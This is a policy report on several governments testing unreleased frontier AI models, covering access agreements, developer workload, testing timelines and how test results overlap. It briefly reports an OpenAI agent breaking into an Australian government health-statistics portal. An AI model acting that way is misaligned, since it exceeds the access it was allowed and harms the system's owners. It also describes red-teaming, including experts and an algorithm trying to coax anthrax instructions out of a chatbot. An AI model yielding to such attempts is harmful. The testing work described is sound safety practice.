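# Duplication, mutual recognition and developer burden when several governments test one AI model

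## Which governments test unreleased AI models, and how does parallel access work?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. Before releasing one, a developer may let an outside body test it for dangers, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, which is called pre-deployment testing. The outside body may be a company, a non-profit organisation or a government tester, meaning a public institute or office that evaluates AI models.

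The government testers with the longest records are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom. Until 2025 they were called the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute. Since 2024 they have tested some of the same models before release, each with its own access. Access is parallel when two or more government testers can work on the same unreleased model during the same period, and sequential when one gets the model only after another has finished.

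Developers have their own reasons to give governments access to unreleased models. Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that companies lack and that bodies like CAISI and AISI, and the agencies they work with, have. A developer can easily check whether its model will answer a question about a pathogen, but judging how much the answer would help an attacker is harder and may require knowledge that governments keep secret.

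The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI as a model for other countries deciding how to handle the same risks. Several of these countries now have their own institutes, and some are seeking the kind of access that the UK and US have.

### The steps of a government test

CAISI and AISI both depend on the developer's consent, so a test usually starts with an agreement between the institute and the company on what they will do together and on what terms. Only the outline of these terms is public. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of CAISI's latest agreements by its parent agency, NIST, mentions evaluation before and after release, joint research, and wording flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

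The developer then gives the tester access. The simplest form is an application programming interface (API), through which the tester's software sends prompts to a model that stays on the developer's machines. A tester who wants to examine the model's internal workings needs further access, for instance to its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour.

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. If a model refuses to plan an attack on a power grid, the tester learns little about whether it could have planned one. Testers can measure that capability with the safeguards off, and can leave them on to measure how much work it takes to get past them.

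The tests vary with the risk. The Star describes four experts in AISI's London building in May 2026 trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in several ways and, when the chatbot declined, turned to a custom algorithm. Microsoft compares such adversarial testing to stress-testing a car's airbags, seatbelts and brakes. In the United States, evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use material they could not show the company.

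Afterwards, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do about it. NIST calls any resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Companies had the chance to fix these before release, but the number found does not show how many they fixed.

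Publication is the last step, and much stays private. In May 2026 NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That total includes evaluations from both before and after release, so it is a poor guide to how many models CAISI has seen early. The British government is no more forthcoming. In October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not specify all the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

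Institutes also test models that anyone can use, which is easy to mistake for pre-deployment testing. The AI Security Institute has compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, with those of closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Such results are useful to any government and don't require early access. An institute that is said to "test frontier models" may therefore never have tested one before release.

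### Two institutes, one model

The pattern dates from April 2024, when the two institutes signed an agreement. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, it covered joint tests of advanced models, sharing of research insights and model access, and staff transfers. Late that year, the institutes put it into practice by jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the US developer Anthropic, and then OpenAI's o1, each before deployment.

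In outline, the developer makes separate agreements with CAISI and AISI. Each institute gets its own access to the same model, runs its own tests and gives the developer feedback. The institutes can compare findings, but neither has to accept the other's conclusions or get the other's permission to start.

Microsoft is the clearest recent example, because it announced its two agreements together and described what each one covers. It will work with CAISI and NIST on better methods for adversarial assessment, including shared datasets, frameworks and workflows that make evaluations easier to reproduce. Part of this work builds on tools that Microsoft's red team, its in-house group of attackers, developed to detect compromised models. Its research with AISI will cover how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and how well the safeguards against them work. The British agreement also covers how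 chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts, which the American one does not.

The two agreements overlap but are not identical. Both concern the safety of the same company's frontier models, and both will presumably need some of the same engineers. They are also more like research partnerships than inspections. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes AISI referring to "sustained two-way collaboration" between governments and the companies that develop and deploy frontier AI.

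Microsoft does not say exactly when each institute gets a model in its announcement. NIST says in its own announcement that CAISI will evaluate models before public release. The evidence for AISI is more general. The Indian Express reports that major developers have voluntarily agreed to give the institute models before deployment, and Microsoft is probably not an exception.

### What CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office can require

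CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

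Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also directed CAISI to serve as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, though its access to models still comes from the agreements. CAISI has an advantage that no foreign tester can match, because most of the companies concerned are based in the US, which makes the US their home government. NIST says that the agreements should give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". A foreign institute would be unlikely to ask a US company for help with the second of these.

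AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Even so, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

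Anthropic soon released a later model, Mythos 5.1, and made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to an AISI letter quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. In October 2026, after a reported US request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from British testers, Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models. Yet when a reporter asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has money and skilled staff, but it has no major AI developer of its own and no law guaranteeing it access to models.

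The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has a legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 92* sets out. The office may check whether a developer is meeting its obligations if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board. The Commission can then request access through an API or by other means, including access to source code, and can fine a developer that does not comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the power took effect.

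An evaluation therefore usually comes after a request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's power to demand information, under Article 91 of the Act, as the foundation of the system, and evaluations as available if the information falls short or the scientific panel raises an alert. The office may also open a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before it asks for the model.

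*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the Commission request extensive access to a model. Access may extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and tools for inspecting and changing the system's state while it runs. It may include every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds to avoid delaying the tests, and it can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

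The Commission may also appoint outside experts to do the work. It must first examine their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the preceding 12 months. The developer may object to an appointment.

This gives the EU AI Office a firmer claim to access than CAISI or AISI has, but whether the claim covers unreleased models is uncertain. Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" without mentioning release. Article 2 of the Act, however, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, which suggests that the office would normally have to wait. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the European market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and has a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. This emergency power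 does not give the office the regular access in the weeks before a launch that CAISI and AISI have obtained by agreement.

### The ten members of the Network

CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, here the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It started in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members run joint testing exercises, in which several of them evaluate the same model, mainly to compare and improve their methods. Membership does not entitle a government to see a company's unreleased models, so each government has to arrange access itself.

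Australia signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute, so that both sides understand new capabilities and risks. The memorandum has no legal effect, commits neither party to future arrangements, and contains nothing about access to models before release.

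Anthropic's own description, as reported in GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), is that it will share findings on emerging capabilities and risks with Australia and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It also says it has similar arrangements with the institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Japan therefore has an agreement with a developer too, but this does not establish that Japan or Australia gets models as early as the United States and the United Kingdom do, because joint evaluations can take place after launch.

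The Australian institute is also young. In May 2026 the government said it was still being established. The Attorney-General's Department says the institute has since "commenced safety testing of frontier AI systems", which could refer to public models, unreleased ones or both. On its website, the institute mentions memorandums with frontier developers, in the plural, and several joint exercises with other Network members on subjects including testing across languages and the risks of AI agents.

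Australia may soon replace goodwill with law. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the company did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email address. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies that operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties:

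- maintaining security controls through development and deployment
- identifying and managing serious risks
- allowing independent evaluation of models
- reporting incidents rapidly
- publishing safety and security frameworks
- responding to updated standards

A new regulator would enforce the duties with significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would conduct the evaluations, according to officials cited in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

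So far the government has only announced the plan. It has published no draft bill, no threshold for deciding which models count, and no starting date, although cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* expects legislation to reach parliament in early 2027. It is also unclear whether companies would have to allow the evaluation before release or only at some point. The EU's power to demand access had already been in force for three months when Albanese called Australia "a first mover", a remark reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, a professional body, questioned where the people able to carry out such tests would come from.

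Less is public about the remaining five members. Microsoft says it wants to pursue research and evaluation with other institutes around the world and through the Network, but it announces agreements with only two government institutes, CAISI and AISI. It mentions institutions in Singapore and South Korea, along with others in Japan and India, as partners in a project to extend AILuminate, a set of safety and security benchmarks, to more languages and cultures, but that project involves no promise of early access. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention Canada, France or Kenya, and none of the five is among the governments that GovTech Review connects with Anthropic. An institute could have access that neither side has announced, but on the public evidence only two of the ten members have a record of testing models before release.

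| Network member | Basis for access to models | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISI) | Agreements with five developers | Documented |
| United Kingdom (AISI) | Voluntary agreements with major developers | Documented, with gaps in 2026 |
| European Union (AI Office) | Statute, since August 2026 | Uncertain, apart from emergency measures |
| Japan | Arrangement with Anthropic | Not confirmed |
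| Australia | Memorandum with Anthropic; law proposed | Not confirmed |
| Canada, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | No agreement named in the announcements above | Not confirmed |

### To test, to see results, or to approve

When a government says it wants "access" to a new model, it may mean any of three things, which place very different demands on a developer.

A government may want to test a model itself. The developer then has to provide a working connection to the model or a copy of it, perhaps with the safeguards removed, and staff who can answer questions. The government needs evaluators who know what to look for and a secure place to work. CAISI and AISI have asked for and obtained such access, and Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the EU AI Office to demand it.

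A government may be content to see someone else's test results. That takes a report and permission to share it, and the model never has to leave the company. Australia has moved some way in this direction with a second memorandum, signed with the United Kingdom. The Australian Government's (2026) overview, published on 25 May, describes sharing information and expertise on new capabilities and risks, along with best practices for testing and joint research. It does not promise Australia the test report on any particular model. A government with a small institute might get most of what it needs this way, but it may find it hard to trust the findings, since it did not run the tests and may not know exactly how the other institute ran them.

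Finally, the government may want to decide whether the release goes ahead. This takes legal authority or enough influence that the company prefers not to refuse. The agreements with CAISI and AISI provide for evaluation and research, and the public accounts of them mention no right to block a launch. The Commission comes closer when it uses its emergency power to keep a model off the European market, but that power is for enforcing the AI Act, and the Commission does not have to approve every new model before release.

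In practice the requests can easily overlap. If an institute with no power to block a launch finds a serious flaw two days beforehand, the company may well delay anyway. A government that asks only for results may ask for the model too if the results alarm it. Even so, it helps to know which request a government is making, because that determines how many people have to handle the model and whether anyone has to wait.

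More governments are making such requests, and the growth will not stop at the Network's current members. The AI Security Institute published a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI safety in June 2026, a month after it announced its closer partnership with Australia. If all ten original members made separate testing agreements with the five developers that now work with CAISI, there would be 50 agreements, compared with ten for two testers. If the members also exchanged their findings in pairs, as the US and UK do, they would need 45 such arrangements instead of one. Not every government will ask for that much, and some may be satisfied with another institute's report. But the US–UK pattern developed between two testers that already trusted each other, and it doesn't show how testing would work with ten.

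## What does each additional government tester cost a developer?

Each additional government tester takes up more of a developer's staff time and computing power and may delay a release. Any delay depends mostly on whether the testers work at the same time or one after another. Companies and their industry bodies have complained about outside testing and reporting, but none of the complaints discussed below includes an estimate of the burden one more tester adds.

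Governments are a minority of the outside bodies that test unreleased models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists nine outside evaluators for OpenAI's GPT-5. Only two, CAISI and AISI, are government testers. A third government would have been the model's tenth outside tester, and OpenAI would presumably have had a routine for much of what the new tester needed.

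### The work behind one test

The developer and the institute must first negotiate a contract that covers what the institute may test, who may see the results and what either side may publish. In principle they do this once, but CAISI has already reopened its 2024 agreements.

The developer also has to check that the institute can protect confidential information. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes lists of named staff with access, code names for each main AI company and each pre-deployment test, and regular attempts to break into the institute's own systems. A developer's security team needs time to review such arrangements, mostly before the first test. For later tests, the team should only need to check what has changed.

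UK AISI asks developers for both the version of the model due for release and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for particular tasks.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what OpenAI set up for a single outside tester, a non-profit that measures how far models could help someone misuse biology. OpenAI disabled its biological-risk filters and supplied several checkpoints (snapshots of a model at different stages) and a version that did not refuse requests.

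A developer has to make such a version only once per model, and any number of testers can then use it. But each tester needs its own account, with its own usage limits and often a guarantee that the developer won't record the prompts and answers. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it sets the limits separately for each testing partner.

The developer bears the cost of any computing power that a tester uses but does not pay for. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has disclosed that it can use AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power it consumes, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Google and xAI give evaluators higher usage limits than ordinary customers, while the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it sets no cap. A government institute could pay for its own usage, but its tests would still compete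 for chips just before a launch.

The demand on engineers' time is probably the hardest part of the burden to reduce. UK AISI wants regular technical discussions, before and during the tests, with the staff who have the most experience evaluating the model. They are likely to be busy with the release. Each institute will have its own questions for them, and when a test gives an odd result, someone has to find out whether the model, the test or a faulty connection caused it.

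After the tests, the developer has to deal with the findings. Outside organisations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce these findings and compared them with its own investigations. At Google, internal experts review the outputs that outside testers collect, rate how harmful they are and write the reports. If two testers find the same flaw, the developer can skip some of this work the second time, but only after someone has recognised that it is the same flaw.

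Publishing a tester's results takes a final round of work. OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval before they publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI also writes its own summary of each tester's key findings and asks the tester to check it for accuracy. Each additional tester adds another text to negotiate. A government may be less willing than a non-profit to let a company edit what it tells the public.

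| Part of the work | When the developer has to do it | Could several testers share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the agreement | Once per tester, and again if either side reopens it | Partly, with a standard contract |
| Security vetting | Once per tester, with later updates | Partly, if they follow the same security rules |
| Making a version with reduced safeguards | Once per model | Yes |
| Setting up accounts and usage limits | For every tester, with changes for each model | No |
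| Computing power | For every tester and model | Not if each runs its own tests |
| Engineers' support | For every tester and model | Partly, with joint briefings |
| Answering findings | For every tester and model | Partly, where findings match |
| Reviewing publications | For every tester and publication | Only if they publish together |

### Cost and calendar time with 2, 5 and 10 testers

A simple formula separates the shared work from the rest:

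cost = F + n × v

A developer does some work, F, only once per model, however many governments test it, such as making a version without refusals. Each tester also adds some work, v, such as answering that institute's questions. The first tester therefore requires F + v of work and each later one adds only v, so n testers require F + nv in total.

If all testers have access in parallel and start together, testing takes as much calendar time as the longest single test. If they get access one after another, it takes as long as all the tests added together.

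This example uses invented numbers to show how a developer's workload grows with each additional tester. Suppose the developer spends 60 person-days per model on preparation shared by all testers, so F is 60. Each tester then needs 20 person-days per model of support, answers and review. Each new tester also requires an agreement and security check that take 40 person-days, or 10 per model when spread over four models, so v is 30. Every test lasts 20 business days.

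| Government testers | Developer's work (person-days) | Work per tester (person-days) | Calendar time, parallel (business days) | Calendar time, sequential (business days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 210 | 42 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 360 | 36 | 20 | 200 |

With ten testers instead of two, the developer does three times as much work. The total of 360 person-days is roughly a year and a half of one employee's time. The sequential schedule is a much bigger problem, because it takes 200 business days (40 weeks), and a frontier model delayed that long may no longer be at the frontier.

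Parallel access avoids the wait but requires more staff at once. In the example, each tester needs 20 person-days of help during or around a 20-day test, or one employee working full time. Ten simultaneous tests would therefore occupy about ten employees for four weeks, while a single employee could support all ten tests if they ran one after another. A developer can't simply hire ten people for a month, because the staff supporting testers have to know the model well.

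The formula treats v as fixed, but in practice it could rise or fall. It would fall if institutes accepted the same contract and used the same connection to the model. An institute that tests every release also takes less work per test than one that tests occasionally. In the example, a government that tests only one model takes 60 person-days of the developer's time instead of 30, because the set-up work isn't spread over later tests.

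However, v would rise if every government wanted its information in a different form. Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared what American, European, British and multilateral frameworks asked developers to document in 2024. It found few serious conflicts so far, largely because the frameworks said little about the form and content of the documents. It warned that inconsistencies could appear as the rules became more detailed. A document that a developer writes once is part of F, but if ten governments want ten different versions, most of that work moves into v.

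The time rule is also too simple in places. Under parallel access, testing lasts as long as the slowest tester takes. If nine institutes take 10 days each and the tenth takes 30, the parallel schedule lasts 30 days. A serious finding can lengthen either schedule, since the developer may have to change the model and some testers will want to test the new version.

Outside tests don't always add their full length to the schedule. Developers run their own tests before a release, and an outside test that runs alongside them delays the release only if it finishes after them. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one to be released. It could then use the last weeks to check how the final model differs from the proxy. How similar a proxy has to be was an open scientific question when the institute wrote about it.

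When the schedule is crowded, the developer could also keep its launch date and give the testers less time, which would lower the quality of the tests.

### How long outside testers have had

The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had to a model before its release. OpenAI reported more than two weeks and at most three for GPT-5, Google reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. These figures are self-reported and cover only the evaluator with the longest access to each model, so others may have had much less.

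The comparison gives only one date for a government tester. AISI got access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic launched the model.

A year later, some testers had even less time. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. He expects the shortage of time to get worse.

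Whether four days is enough depends on the test. UK AISI has described three levels:

- Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests add manual work and some attacks by experts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests can include full expert attacks and studies of how much the model helps real people, and can take several weeks.

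On that scale, four business days would be enough to run automated tests but not to check and report the results properly. AISI tries to save time by designing its tests and drafting its reports before the model arrives. This is hard to do for the most informative tests, because testers design them in response to what the model does. A developer that allows only a few days therefore limits the kind of testing as well as its length.

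Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, evaluators' own set of minimum conditions for independent assessments. Under AEF-1, a tester often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had four business days to test Astra.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which the EU published in July 2025 for general-purpose AI, describes how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer that signs it promises its evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives the same number as an example, stating that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and most evaluation methods. A separate appendix extends the promise of adequate time to independent external evaluators, along with adequate access, computing power and engineering support.

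The 20 days are therefore an example of adequate time, and a developer could argue that a simple test needs less. The same appendix lets signatories go without external evaluators if they can't find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, or if the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers have a strong incentive to sign it because EU regulators will assume that signatories that follow the code comply with the Act.

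These provisions do not require a separate evaluator for each government, so one qualified organisation could test a model for a given risk and satisfy the code. The code makes each test longer but does not increase the number of testers required. Any evaluation that the EU AI Office carried out under its own legal powers would be additional.

Twenty business days is a large part of the time between releases. OpenAI gave a limited group of organisations access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its next flagship, came out 69 days later, on 3 September. That interval contained 49 weekdays, enough for two 20-day tests in sequence but not three. Even if each institute took only the five days that SecureBio was promised, ten tests in sequence would have needed 50. The time available for testing was also shorter than 49 weekdays,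 because a new model is not ready for testing on the day the previous one comes out. This is one interval at one company, and other developers may release models less often.

Astra also shows how late a developer may learn which tests it needs. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. It published the system card 19 weekdays later. An institute that asked for 20 business days when it learned of the danger would still have been testing when the card was published. A second institute that had to wait for the first to finish would not have started.

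### What developers object to

Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) criticises the obligations to outside testers in the draft EU code. The paper went to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the Bundestag's lobby register entry, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025). The draft expected developers to give external evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, as well as "non-restrictive" access, on request. Microsoft objected that this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies let selected assessors in on strict conditions. It wanted the code to recognise other methods that work after release, such as outside research and rewards for people who report flaws.

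In the paper, Microsoft also warned of "redundant expectations that risk diverting safety resources". The engineers who help an outside tester are often the ones who would otherwise be looking for dangers, so a test that produces nothing new can make a model slightly less safe. But Microsoft was criticising the draft's commitments in general and did not discuss several governments testing the same model.

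The final code kept the provisions on time, engineering support and computing power, and it requires "adequate" access. Microsoft has since made agreements with CAISI and AISI and says it wants to work with more institutes. The company evidently accepts some outside testers when it can choose them and negotiate the terms, but in 2025 it resisted a general duty to serve evaluators who ask.

Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector told the European Commission that the reporting obligations in the third draft of the code were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. More testers would add to this reporting work, but the complaint was about reports, so it is weak evidence about the burden of tests.

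The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, supports outside assessment in what it calls appropriate contexts. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that repeating a developer's tests in full takes "substantial time and computational resources that impose real costs", but does not estimate those costs. Assessors more commonly repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as a finding that a model falls just short of a dangerous capability.

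The forum also points to a shortage of experts who know both how to bring out a model's capabilities and how a biological or cyber attack works. Assessors lack common technical standards, which makes their results difficult to compare. If two institutes reach different results, the developer may have to work out whether the model or the tests caused the difference. With ten institutes, this work could easily become one of the larger parts of v.

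Belfield (2024), an academic who favours regulation, makes the argument against duplicate government testing most directly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He predicts that companies "will not want to provide access in lots of different, tailored ways" and will resist giving the same information repeatedly or waiting for many rounds of tests that yield the same evidence. He expects them to prefer some harmonisation between the institutes.

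In the model above, tailored access raises v, repeated requests turn shared work into work the developer must redo for each tester, and many rounds turn a parallel schedule into a sequential one. The last change adds the most to the developer's burden. The objections therefore apply most strongly to governments that don't coordinate, and much less to ten institutes that start on the same day with the same documents. But they are one researcher's prediction of what companies would want, and the companies' own statements above are less specific.

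Belfield also offers a reply. He proposes rules that apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and argues that complying would cost a small fraction of what such models cost to develop. The invented example above fits this view. If a person-day costs $2,000, which is also an invented figure, the developer's work for ten testers would cost $720,000, less than 0.1% of a billion-dollar training run. That total excludes computing power and any losses from delaying the release by a few weeks. The losses from delay could be far larger than the total.

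Part of his reply is out of date. In 2024 he assumed that companies would carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year. But institutes want to test releases, which don't always require a new training run, and OpenAI's came ten weeks apart in the summer of 2026. At that rate, a developer would incur the recurring costs about five times a year. They would probably still be small compared with its spending on development, but the staff involved would have little time between rounds of tests.

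A developer decides when its model is ready for outside testers and when to release it. If it leaves four days between the two, it can't fairly blame the testers for the rush. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it should be. A developer that waits alone could lose customers to competitors, who may release first, and a requirement that applied to every developer would reduce that risk.

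Smaller developers have a better case. A contract with a government institute is about as long for a company with 100 employees as for one with 5,000, and the institute will ask both much the same questions. In the example with ten testers, the work comes to 3.6 days per employee at the smaller company and about half an hour per employee at the larger one. If all ten tested at the same time, a tenth of the smaller company's staff would spend four weeks working only on the tests.

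The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lets smaller signatories ask the EU AI Office for support or resources in arranging external evaluations, but doesn't guarantee that they will get any. Belfield's threshold would exempt most small companies, on the assumption that only very rich ones can train a frontier model. If cheaper training methods made that assumption false, small developers would have to deal with as many institutes as OpenAI does, with far fewer staff.

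## How much do government tests overlap, and when is repetition useful?

Each additional tester costs a developer staff time and computing power. What the developer and the public get in return depends on how much of the new tester's work another institute has already done. Two institutes that test the same model may be doing any of three things:

- running the same test, such as one set of questions with one method of scoring
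- running different tests of the same risk, for instance when one institute gives a model hacking puzzles and the other has experts use it to attack a simulated company network
- testing different risks or languages, for instance when one institute works on biological weapons and the other on fraud in Swahili

Governments fully duplicate each other's work only when they run the same test, and even then the repeat can be worthwhile if the first tester made a mistake. Two different tests of the same risk can each reveal something the other misses. Tests of different risks overlap little, though they may take up the time of the same engineers at the developer.

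### What a second tester adds

Suppose that a model has a flaw and that each tester has a probability p of finding it. A single tester then misses it with probability 1 − p. If n testers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a flaw that is hard to find, one that each tester has a 50% chance of finding, and one that is easy to find.

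| 1 tester | 2 testers | 5 testers | 10 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each tester has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, a second tester raises the chance that at least one finds it by 25 percentage points, while the sixth to tenth together add only 3 points. If each has a 10% chance, the sixth to tenth still add 24 points. Having many testers is therefore useful mainly for finding flaws that are hard to detect.

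A second tester could also examine a risk that nobody has tested yet. If each test independently has probability p of finding a given flaw, retesting the same risk finds a flaw that the first test missed with probability p(1 − p), while testing a new risk finds a flaw with probability p. When p is 50%, these probabilities are 25% and 50%. In that case, if both areas have about as many flaws, retesting is the better choice only when flaws in the first area are more than twice as serious.

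Repeating another government's test is more useful than testing for something new only if the flaws that test looks for are more than 1/(1 − p) times as serious, where p is the share of flaws that testers find. If testers find 90% of flaws, the threshold is 10 times, so repetition is hard to justify. If they find only 10%, the threshold is 1.1 times, and a second attempt is almost as good as testing for something new.

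More testers also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of reporting a problem that doesn't exist, ten independent testers have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, which the developer then has to investigate.

### The Network's three joint testing exercises

The Network's joint testing exercises are the best public evidence of how well different institutes' results agree. They are weaker evidence of how often a second institute catches a danger that the first one missed, because the Network designed them to improve testing methods. The institutes used openly available models in the first two exercises and do not report using any unreleased model in the third.

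| Exercise | Models | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking tasks |
| July 2025 | Two anonymised models in each of two parts | Agents: data leakage and fraud in nine languages, hacking tasks |

The clearest duplication was in the pilot. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, CAISI, AISI and Singapore's institute each ran the same benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. On the maths problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but CAISI measured 96.4% accuracy and Singapore 89.9%.

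The three institutes exchanged code and logs to find out why their scores differed. Their programs differed in how they extracted the model's final answer and in how much text it could write. After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with AISI's 94.8%. Without the other institutes' results, Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its first figure.

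On the reading test, CAISI scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and AISI at 73.3. The institutes had deliberately given the model different instructions, and CAISI had spent extra time refining its own, so the different scores were not the result of a mistake. An institute that wants to know what a skilled user could get a model to do needs the highest score anyone can get, so a low score from a second institute that tried less hard should not reassure anyone.

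In early 2025 the institutes mostly divided the work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, which Singapore then put to both models in all ten languages, from English and French to Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the models past their safeguards. Another AI model scored the answers, and people at the institutes checked them in the languages they knew.

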